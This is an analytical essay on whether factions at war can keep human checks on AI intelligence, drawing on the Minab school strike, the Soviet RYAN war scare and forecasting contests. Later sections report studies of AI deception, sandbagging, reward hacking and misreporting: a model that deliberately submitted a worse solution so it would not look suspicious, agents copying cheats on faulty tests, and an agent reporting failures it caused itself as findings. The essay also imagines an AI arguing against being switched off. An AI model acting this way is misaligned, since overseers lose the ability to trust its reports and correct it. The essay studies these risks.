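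This seems to conflict with CNN's account that software warned that the data was old. The two reports may describe different software or different people. Commanders could have bypassed alerts in the target-development platform while staff elsewhere in CENTCOM waited for a warning from Maven. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders cannot tell how many people saw the alerts, or whether any of those people also worked with Maven.

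It is also unclear how the school got from the database to the day's list of strikes. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, whereas Albergotti's sources traced it to a list that people had made. Both accounts could be right if Maven selected or ranked entries that people had put in the database years before. Maven could then have presented an old human mistake to the staff as a new AI recommendation.

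David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. All of these accounts are compatible with his view. A commander can formally choose every target and still have no independent check if the reviewers, the software and the commander all rely on the same wrong entry.

The same kind of mistake happened before the military had tools like Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because military databases did not contain its new address. An intelligence officer tried to raise doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The school could therefore have ended up on a target list without AI. The stronger argument against AI is that people may have checked less because they thought it was checking for them.

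### The people who were supposed to catch such errors

Some of the staffing cuts fell on people whose job was to prevent strikes like this one. Congress had created the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help the military avoid harming civilians. Hegseth had "dramatically scaled back" the office, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, and its staff reportedly fell from 40 to nine.

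A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the office had also stopped updating the no-strike lists, which record places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces should not attack. "They have no budget," he said. CENTCOM's spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person assigned to this work, but did not say how many it had.

The cuts cannot have caused the original error, because the database entry was wrong by about 2016 and had gone uncorrected for years when Hegseth took office in 2025. The same former official said people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there, so a full staff might have missed the school too. But the cuts removed people who had a reason to ask about civilians, just before CENTCOM had to prepare thousands of targets.

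The military had been losing targeting specialists for much longer. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The decline began before AI took over any of the work, so AI can't have caused it. But when the military brought in faster targeting software, it already had too few people to question the output.

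Shanahan did not accept any of this as an excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this step for the opening strikes of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has established publicly whether the review included vetting.

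### Checking after the strike

A military can also learn whether its targeting works by studying what it hit. US forces do this through a three-stage battle damage assessment. The first two stages answer basic questions, such as whether a weapon struck the intended target. For the Minab strike, these stages were complete within a week, and their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

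By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. One said senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth later fired the agency's director.

A US official gave CNN a different reason, saying the Pentagon meant its separate investigation to replace the third stage because the case needed someone outside both CENTCOM and the agencies involved in the strike. That is a serious argument, since the DIA was responsible for the outdated data and would have been examining its own mistake. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time. The DIA's analysts could have supplied evidence while an outsider decided who was at fault.

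The investigator, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted an initial report in April. CENTCOM kept it, and only a handful of officers could see the interviews with the people involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said that commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used this information to avoid similar errors. The official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

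Congress could not find out much either. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that Democratic senators had asked the administration to disclose the findings within a week. In his letter later that month, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. The answer would show whether the 2019 analyst failed to use an existing channel or never had one. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

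The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting rules and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This could help with the kind of error that led to the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person. Such software might well have flagged the school, which was easy to find in public sources.

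Commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts they already had, and some staff trusted Maven to find bad data. More automated checking could strengthen both habits. It would work only if a named person had enough time to investigate each alert and the authority to hold back a strike until they finished.

### How far the lesson extends

The Minab strike concerned a target list, and anyone with a recent photograph could have seen that the building was no longer part of the base. A strategic assessment, such as whether a neighbour's leaders have decided to attack, cannot be checked with a photograph.

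That could make checks on strategic assessments more likely to fail, but such assessments also get more attention. The school was one entry among thousands, and perhaps no senior official thought about it individually. A warning of war would go to the president, and several agencies would argue over it. We therefore can't estimate from the strike how often a false warning would get through, but it does show that a government can act on wrong information even when the correct information is in its own files.

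Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven or Claude was misaligned. People entered the wrong data, left it uncorrected and reportedly bypassed the warnings. But a misaligned AI would not have needed to hide the analyst's note or silence the alerts for the strike to go ahead, because the note was already in a system that the target database could not reach and the commanders were in a hurry.

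## How could a faction at war end up with no check outside the AI?

The military that struck the school in Minab still had analysts who could have caught the mistake. A faction could end up in a worse position, with nobody outside the AI able to judge what it reports about a rival. No one has to choose this outcome, because a series of decisions that each look sensible could lead there:

1. Factions in a rivalry expect to gain from speed, so they adopt AI before they know how far they can trust it.
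2. People can't keep up with the AI, so the faction moves more of its analysis from people to machines.
3. Analysts who do less analysis lose skill, and their agency has less reason to replace those who leave.
4. As human analysis gets worse, leaders have better reason to follow the AI when the two disagree, and they give it more of the work.
5. A crisis makes the faction doubt the AI, but training new analysts takes years and the faction has only days or weeks.

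When a faction moves work to its AI, its analysts become weaker, which gives it a reason to move more work. This loop can continue without further pressure from the rival. If the faction later suspects its AI, it will have no other way to judge the rival.

An argument with five steps is less certain than any one of them. If each step independently had an 80% chance of holding, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five held. The 80% figure is invented, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

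### Do governments accept the risk in order to move faster?

On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy memo. In it, Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment". He could mean an AI that sometimes misreads an instruction, which may be acceptable in exchange for faster office work. But the phrase also covers an AI with its own goals, and he applies the same rule to much more than office work. One project he wants to speed up would use AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

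Several of his orders make careful checking harder. The department must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test whether a model is misaligned. He lists testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to remove, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Officials will review the funding of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI". These might include a drill in which analysts must work without AI, but perhaps not one that begins with AI and then switches it off.

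The US Navy adopted the same trade-off in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Under its strategy, the Navy measures success partly by how quickly it turns newly captured data into a military response. In the Defense Department's 2023 *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*, officials said they aimed to integrate AI "responsibly and at speed".

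The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, though many use it for routine office tasks.

Hegseth's argument has some force, since a military that tests its AI perfectly and loses the war has gained little. But a government that acts quickly on a false warning could start a war it would otherwise have avoided. Still, the first step requires only that leaders believe speed wins, and there is strong evidence that they do, at least in the United States.

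### How good is the evidence for the other steps?

There is also evidence that AI takes over work analysts used to do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes military decision-support systems as mainly useful for going through raw intelligence and combining it into a coherent picture. The Decoder cites a Navy program that reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, and few organisations would keep doing such a task by hand.

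People may also do less analysis while keeping the same job. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. When these workers used generative AI, they put less effort into analysis and more into managing the AI's output, especially if they had confidence in the AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that military systems also encourage people to defer to AI in this way.

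Exhaustion gives commanders another reason to hand analysis over to AI. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgement as something that fatigue and overload use up. In its example, a tired commander can either rest or let an AI system analyse some of her surveillance reports. The paper recommends a nap in some cases, but a commander under attack may not feel able to take one.

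The evidence that analysts then lose skill is weaker. Studies of programmers and students support it, studies of doctors conflict, and nobody has measured it among intelligence analysts. The claim that agencies cut staff because of AI is mostly conjecture, since the recent American cuts had political motives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests another way to lose staff, called anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can. For example, a student might decide not to spend five years learning a rival's language, and an agency might close the course. The paper presents anticipatory disinvestment as a prediction about the economy.

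Leaders have reason to defer more to an AI as their analysts get weaker, partly because the AI becomes more accurate by comparison. Suppose an AI answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the analysts answer 90% correctly. When they disagree, a leader should usually follow the analysts. If the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%, the leader should usually follow the AI, even though it has not improved. Each decision to follow the AI may be right, but together these decisions deprive analysts of the practice and standing they need to recover. The face-matching study by Hua and colleagues is consistent with this shift toward deference, since people who had been guessing accepted the machine's mistakes more readily than those who had been sure.

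A leader who compares track records could choose sensibly on most days and still make a disastrous choice on the rare question where a misaligned AI has a reason to mislead.

The last step is most certain in a short crisis, because nobody can train an analyst in a week. It is less certain in a long war, because a faction that notices the problem early and survives for several years could rebuild its ability to check the AI. Recovery was slow in the earlier skill model, though.

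### How much is a human confirmation worth?

A faction could lose much of its ability to check the AI's intelligence while people still sign every assessment. As they deferred more to the AI, their signatures would give less assurance that a person had checked the assessment, and the president might not notice.

Suppose the president thinks an AI warning of an attack has a 50% chance of being true, and asks an analyst to check it. Working independently, the analyst confirms 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 true warnings and 100 false ones, she would confirm 80 true and 20 false, so a warning she confirms is 80% likely to be true.

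Now suppose she repeats the AI half the time and actually checks the other half. She confirms all 50 of the true warnings she doesn't check and 40 of the 50 she does, for a total of 90. She also confirms 60 false ones. A warning she confirms is now only 60% likely to be true, since 90 of the 150 she confirms are true.

| How often the analyst repeats the AI | True warnings confirmed, out of 100 | False warnings confirmed, out of 100 | Chance that a confirmed warning is true |
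|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Half the time | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Nine times in ten | 98 | 92 | About 52% |

In the last row, the president learns almost nothing from the analyst's confirmation. But a president who still thinks she is independent will believe the warning is 80% likely to be true, which could be enough to order a strike.

Adding more analysts who usually repeat the AI helps little. If ten analysts each repeat the AI nine times in ten and all of them confirm a warning, the warning is about 65% likely to be true. It would take 22 such analysts to provide as much evidence as one independent analyst. The real benefit is probably even smaller, because these figures assume that the analysts make their mistakes separately, which is unlikely if they read the same AI summary.

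When one of these analysts rejects a warning, the chance that it is true falls to 20%, just as it would if an independent analyst had rejected it, because she only rejects warnings she has checked. But an independent analyst would reject 80 of the 100 false warnings, while one who repeats the AI nine times in ten would reject only eight. A long run without disagreement could therefore mean either that the AI is very good or that nobody is checking it.

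The percentages are illustrative. No one has published a measure of how often intelligence analysts repeat an AI's judgement without making their own.

### When the suspected AI is the only source

The problem is worse if the faction can learn what its rival is doing only through the AI, because it then has no other way to find out whether the AI is exaggerating a threat.

In the border case, suppose the president suspects that the AI has invented or exaggerated the coming attack. The president asks for more evidence, and the AI produces forty more reports of fuel trucks and cancelled leave. When the president asks for a picture of the artillery depots, the AI says that clouds covered them all week. The president then asks how many of the AI's earlier warnings were right, but the AI also compiled that record, so the record is not an independent check.

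An honest AI that had found a real threat could give all these answers, and so could a misaligned AI that wanted the president to believe in a false one. If both would give the same answers, the answers can't help the president tell them apart. A president who first thought the warning was as likely to be false as true should still think so, however many reports the AI supplies.

Later events may not settle the question either. If the president mobilises and no attack follows, the AI can argue that the mobilisation deterred it. If the neighbour mobilises in response, the original warning looks correct. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a similar process, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. When enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Two armies that each expect the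 other to attack could likewise start the war that a false warning predicted.

The same problem makes it hard to clear an honest AI of suspicion. A president who distrusts the AI cannot confirm a true warning from it, and might ignore the warning until the attack begins.

Few factions would be this isolated. Most have diplomats, foreign newspapers, allies and a telephone line to the rival. Even one fact from outside the AI can provide a check, if it would differ depending on whether the AI's reports were true. For example, an analyst might open a commercial satellite photograph without using the AI and see that the shells are still in their depots. A second AI might also help, if it does not share the first one's faults. But people have to maintain these outside sources, and may neglect them during years when the AI seems to make them unnecessary.

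### RYAN, a Soviet precedent

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders built, without any modern AI, a warning system that partly confirmed its own assumptions. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), an American review declassified in 2015, is the fullest official account. It relies partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who defected to Britain.

In 1979 the KGB began using a computer model called RYAN, also called VRYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Around 200 employees fed it data on 40,000 military, political and economic factors. The model weighted and combined these into a score for Soviet power relative to American power, which was always set at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and in grave danger below 40, and by 1984 the score was 45.

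The model measured relative strength, not signs that the United States was about to attack. Its designers assumed that a much stronger United States might strike first. Only someone who already accepted that assumption would see a falling score as a growing danger of attack.

The Board thinks the model may have appealed to Soviet leaders because most of them had trained as engineers and it seemed to turn a confusing question into a number. They received its reports once a month, but the Board could not establish how much the reports influenced their decisions. It found no evidence that military plans depended on the score.

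RYAN was also the name of a huge effort to collect signs of an attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American government was preparing for war. Moscow ordered stations abroad to look for evidence, and by 1983 some had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. The London station had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

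None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed an attack was close, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But the officers kept sending what Moscow had asked for, often without context or a named source. A British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". When the station reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

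The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. Moscow seemed to have many sources in many cities, but they were all answering a question that assumed an attack was coming. The officers had the skill to see the mistake and could read the British newspapers for themselves, but they lacked the standing to tell Moscow it was wrong.

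In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and moved some nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. The Board believes Soviet commanders may have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting the review released, considers the review strong evidence that the fear was real. Elsewhere, the group reports complaints that studies of the episode reuse the same thin evidence, and concludes that Soviet leaders were both frightened and posturing. In early 1984 John McMahon, then acting director of the CIA, noted that Soviet leaders had used international tension before to mobilise their own people, according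 to a memo the group published.

RYAN is a better precedent for circular confirmation than for dependence on AI, because people chose the assumption, entered the data and wrote the reports. If an AI had written the reports from London, there might have been no officers there to doubt them.

### What could a misaligned AI gain?

The London officers exaggerated because their superiors wanted alarming reports. A misaligned AI could exaggerate the rival's threat for its own benefit, since the faction might then give it more data, computing power and authority. It could also steer a decision by leaving out evidence against the option it favored.

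If the faction considered switching the AI off for a few days to test it, the AI could argue that the rival would attack during the pause. The faction would find that argument hard to dismiss because it might be true. An AI that preferred a different outcome could instead play down a real threat.

There is no public evidence that an intelligence AI has done any of this. But some AI models learn to pursue something other than what their developers want. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's output and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to get high scores. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

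In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in its reinforcement learning and trained copies on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

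The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could not finish the task without breaking the promise. The table shows how often each version broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

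The later version's behavior depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. Tests of harmless choices in programming style did too, although the increase was less clear in some of them.

These versions of o3 had not received safety training, so the results do not show how often the released model would lie. The researchers also planted the beliefs. And a model that pursues a good score will not necessarily pursue power or favor a side in a war.

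An AI that wants a good score could still corrupt intelligence. If commanders rate alarming reports highly, as Moscow did, a reward-seeking AI has a reason to write more of them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker with a flawed grader will pursue what looks correct over what is correct. A faction that has lost its independent analysts is a flawed grader, because it can no longer tell an accurate assessment from a convincing one. Losing human checks could therefore make the AI's reports less accurate and their errors harder to find.

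Newer models show related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even when neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Analysts who read an AI's explanation for a warning may therefore miss part of what led the AI to give that warning.

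### What could break the loop?

Some writers expect whole societies to keep growing more dependent on AI, which could happen without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that insist on human judgement may fall behind those that hand more power to AI. Leaders would still formally make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI what to do, and any review of its advice might depend on more AI.

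They also point out that even dictators have needed people to staff their security services, and that those people could refuse an order. An analyst can similarly refuse to sign an assessment she thinks is false. If AI replaces her, the faction loses that protection along with her expertise.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios describe only the forces that speed up the process. Societies also argue, resist and change course, and one of the models he criticises explicitly assumes "no external disruptions". The objection also applies to the five-step argument, because several things could interrupt the steps.

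Even an obvious failure may not turn leaders against the AI. After the Minab strike, US Central Command reportedly tightened its targeting rules but also began using more AI to verify intelligence.

Rivalry can also encourage a faction to keep human checks. An enemy that knows the faction relies on AI has a strong reason to deceive it, for example with decoys or false radio traffic. A faction that survives being deceived may decide to keep more analysts. But it first has to discover the deception, which is difficult if the same AI investigates what went wrong.

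Training could make people who use AI less likely to defer to it. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, which is a reason to doubt that deference is inevitable. According to Kahn and colleagues, the cadets' training includes making decisions with AI.

Leaders who cannot check a warning can still compare the harm that would follow from being wrong either way. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended this approach after finding that American analysts had confidently but wrongly dismissed the Soviet fear of attack as propaganda in 1984. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, with a rough probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In the border case, the president could compare the harm from waiting a day if the attack is real with the harm from striking first if it is not. This would work less well if the AI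 also supplied the estimates of harm.

RYAN lost its influence gradually. By mid-1984, KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that the orders to look for an attack had become a ritual. When a London officer raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with a swear word. The Board thinks RYAN probably lost influence mainly because the expected attack had not come after more than two years. Some of the leaders who most feared an attack were also gone. The chief of the general staff lost his post in 1984, and the defence minister died that December.

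Soviet leaders had time to discover their mistake because it never led them to attack. A faction that strikes first on a false warning loses that chance, since the war that follows will hide that no attack was coming.

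## Is deference a mistake if the AI is more accurate, or if a second AI can check it?

A faction that can no longer check its AI may have lost little if its analysts were less accurate than the AI. Even with training and secret sources, human analysts have badly misjudged some of the most important questions they faced. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies advised President Kennedy that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first ones had already arrived. In October 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence still thought war was unlikely the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

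People also sometimes reject correct advice from machines, and ignoring a better source is harmful in a war. Suppose a faction's commanders face 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an enemy brigade has left its base. Their AI gets 5% wrong and their analysts get 20% wrong. If the commanders always side with the analysts, they make 200 mistakes instead of the 50 they would make by always siding with the AI. Some of the extra 150 mistakes will get people killed, and an enemy that trusts a similar AI will avoid them. The danger from misalignment is less certain, because the AI might never mislead anyone.

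### How AI compares with the best forecasters

Those percentages are invented, but forecasting contests offer real comparisons between people and AI systems. Both estimate the chance of future events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known.

In the newest results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

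Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

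Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published the same month, disputes that conclusion. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Those forecasters also worked mostly alone, although research shows that teams do better.

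Good Judgment's most important objection for intelligence work is that AI systems may be copying people. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price on some prediction markets, where people bet on or forecast events. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they received. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this does not show that people are better. But few markets have useful information about a secret mobilisation. An AI that relies on human forecasts may be less accurate where none are available, and a faction that dismisses its analysts loses some of the forecasts its AI could have used.

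The Metaculus contest addresses part of Good Judgment's criticism, since its professionals made new forecasts as a team and still finished almost level with the AI. The forecaster de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. On questions of this kind, AI is now roughly as good as the best human forecasters, and probably better than most intelligence analysts, few of whom would place near the top of such a contest.

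### Analysis beyond forecasting

An analyst also has to choose the question, notice what is missing and explain what the evidence means. AI still seems weaker at this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round in which the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria for human staff. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that need judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures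 as a key finding about the models, although its own settings had caused them. An intelligence AI could similarly mistake a gap in its own collection for a sign of what the rival is doing.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research, so they are only a rough guide to intelligence work. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a closer test in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the war against Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news the public could have read by then. The models often reasoned well about incentives and military constraints. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving several governments. At first they predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly, but they moved towards predicting a longer war as the news came in.

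AI may also know less about obscure conflicts. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters predicted escalation every time in the conflicts that get the least news coverage. Its general knowledge of a country was less useful than the only inputs to a simple statistical model, eleven numbers about recent events. The best current models are much stronger, but a faction in a small war should test its AI on that war before relying on the AI's record elsewhere.

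### From a good record to trust

An AI's good track record is a reason to defer to it only if its errors are unintentional and the new crisis resembles the cases in the record. Both conditions are hard to confirm before a war.

Few crises end in a way that shows whether a judgment about them was right. Suppose an AI has judged ten crises correctly in a row. Even if the crises were all alike, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1%, the AI would need to judge about 300 crises without a mistake.

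Adding easier questions lengthens an AI's track record but can hide its most important failures. If an AI puts the chance of an attack at 1% every day for a year, and an attack comes on one of those days, its Brier score is about 0.003. That is far better than the superforecasters' 0.081, because nothing happens on most days, but the AI still missed the one event its users needed to know about. Forecasting contests also seldom involve an enemy planting false evidence to mislead a contestant, as a rival preparing a surprise attack would.

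Even a misaligned AI could get routine questions right, so a good record on them is weak evidence that it wouldn't mislead when its own goals are at stake.

Even so, suspecting that the AI is misaligned does not always justify ignoring it. Suppose an honest AI is wrong about 5% of attack warnings, a misaligned one would certainly mislead the president about this warning, and the analysts are wrong 20% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, its answer has a 14.5% chance of being wrong (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%), so the president should still trust it more than the analysts. The analysts become more reliable once the chance of misalignment passes about 16%, but nobody knows how to measure that chance so precisely.

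The president can use both sources. If the analysts work independently of this AI, both will be wrong in only 2.9% of cases. They will disagree in about 29% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 60% of those. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look for more evidence, but usually not enough reason to overrule the AI. If no more evidence can arrive in time, following the AI is still the better choice, unless one mistake would do far more harm than the other.

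A comparison of accuracy can show that a faction should usually accept the AI's conclusion over its analysts' when they disagree, but the faction still gains from having the analysts challenge it.

### Human checkers fail in new crises too

Supporters of deference can reply that a crisis unlike any in the AI's record is also unlike any in the analysts' experience. The 1962 estimate failed partly because its writers reasoned that missiles in Cuba would break with past Soviet practice. If analysts do no better than chance in such a crisis, they will contradict the AI half the time whether it is right or wrong, so their dissent will not help anyone judge whether the AI is wrong.

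People can also have hidden goals. Ana Montes, a leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years. Her reputation did not protect the agency, and an AI's good record would not protect it either.

Both cases are reasons not to treat human judgement as the safe option, but they also show how a group whose members differ can recover from mistakes. John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed with his own analysts about Cuba and pressed for more reconnaissance flights. In October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles. McCone's opinion alone would not have settled the question, but it was a reason to look. In Montes's case, a colleague reported his suspicions of her in 1996, though investigators took five more years to catch her. He could report her because he didn't share her loyalties, whereas a thousand copies of one AI model might all share the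 same goal.

### What a second AI can add

A faction could instead use an AI from another developer to check the first. Unlike human checkers, a second AI could search all two million items in the border case before morning. Its training data might include information that the first system's lacked. It might also be free of any hidden goal that emerged during the first system's training.

The benefit of a second AI depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of false reports. If their failures are independent, 1% of false reports get past both (10% × 10%). If the second AI misses nearly everything the first one misses, nearly 10% get past both, so the second AI adds almost nothing.

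| Share of the first AI's misses that the second also misses | False reports that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 90 |

A less accurate checker can be more useful if its errors are independent of the first AI's. Suppose the first AI has accepted 100 false reports. An analyst who misses 20% of false reports, independently of that AI, would let 20 of them through. A second AI that misses only 10% overall, but shares half of the first AI's failures, would let 50 through.

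Two assessors that rely on the same data, model or assumptions can make the same mistakes. These are called correlated errors, and they are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Wrong answers matched more often when the two models came from the same company. They also matched more often when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, the most accurate AI systems a faction could buy may also be the least able to catch one another's mistakes.

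These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong. They don't measure how often that happens, so they don't show which row of the table is realistic. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives more direct evidence, but from a small sample. On six of 46 difficult science questions, all four models tested, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, were wrong. When the OpenAI model and one of the Anthropic models both missed a question, they often gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the overlap could have been chance.

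Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A faction with 15 AIs might nearly always have the right answer among them, but voting would not always find it. Someone would need to investigate why one AI disagreed.

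Results from forecasting contests are more encouraging. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, recommends combining several models from different developers. In one tournament in autumn 2025, 86% of the winners combined forecasts, and some builders chose an extra model because its errors differed from the others'. The quality of the combined systems also matters. Wilson found that in the summer 2026 contest, the team of ten top AI systems almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points.

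The points above concern honest mistakes, but two AIs can also share an incentive to mislead, even if their developers and data differ. For example, both might exaggerate threats if commanders reward alarming reports. And no matter who built the second AI, it will not find the artillery shells if it reads only the forty items that the first one selected.

### Cheating among AI agents

A checker can also pick up the behavior of the system it checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads among AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted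 such code as cheating.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The instructions also mattered. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests.

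Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

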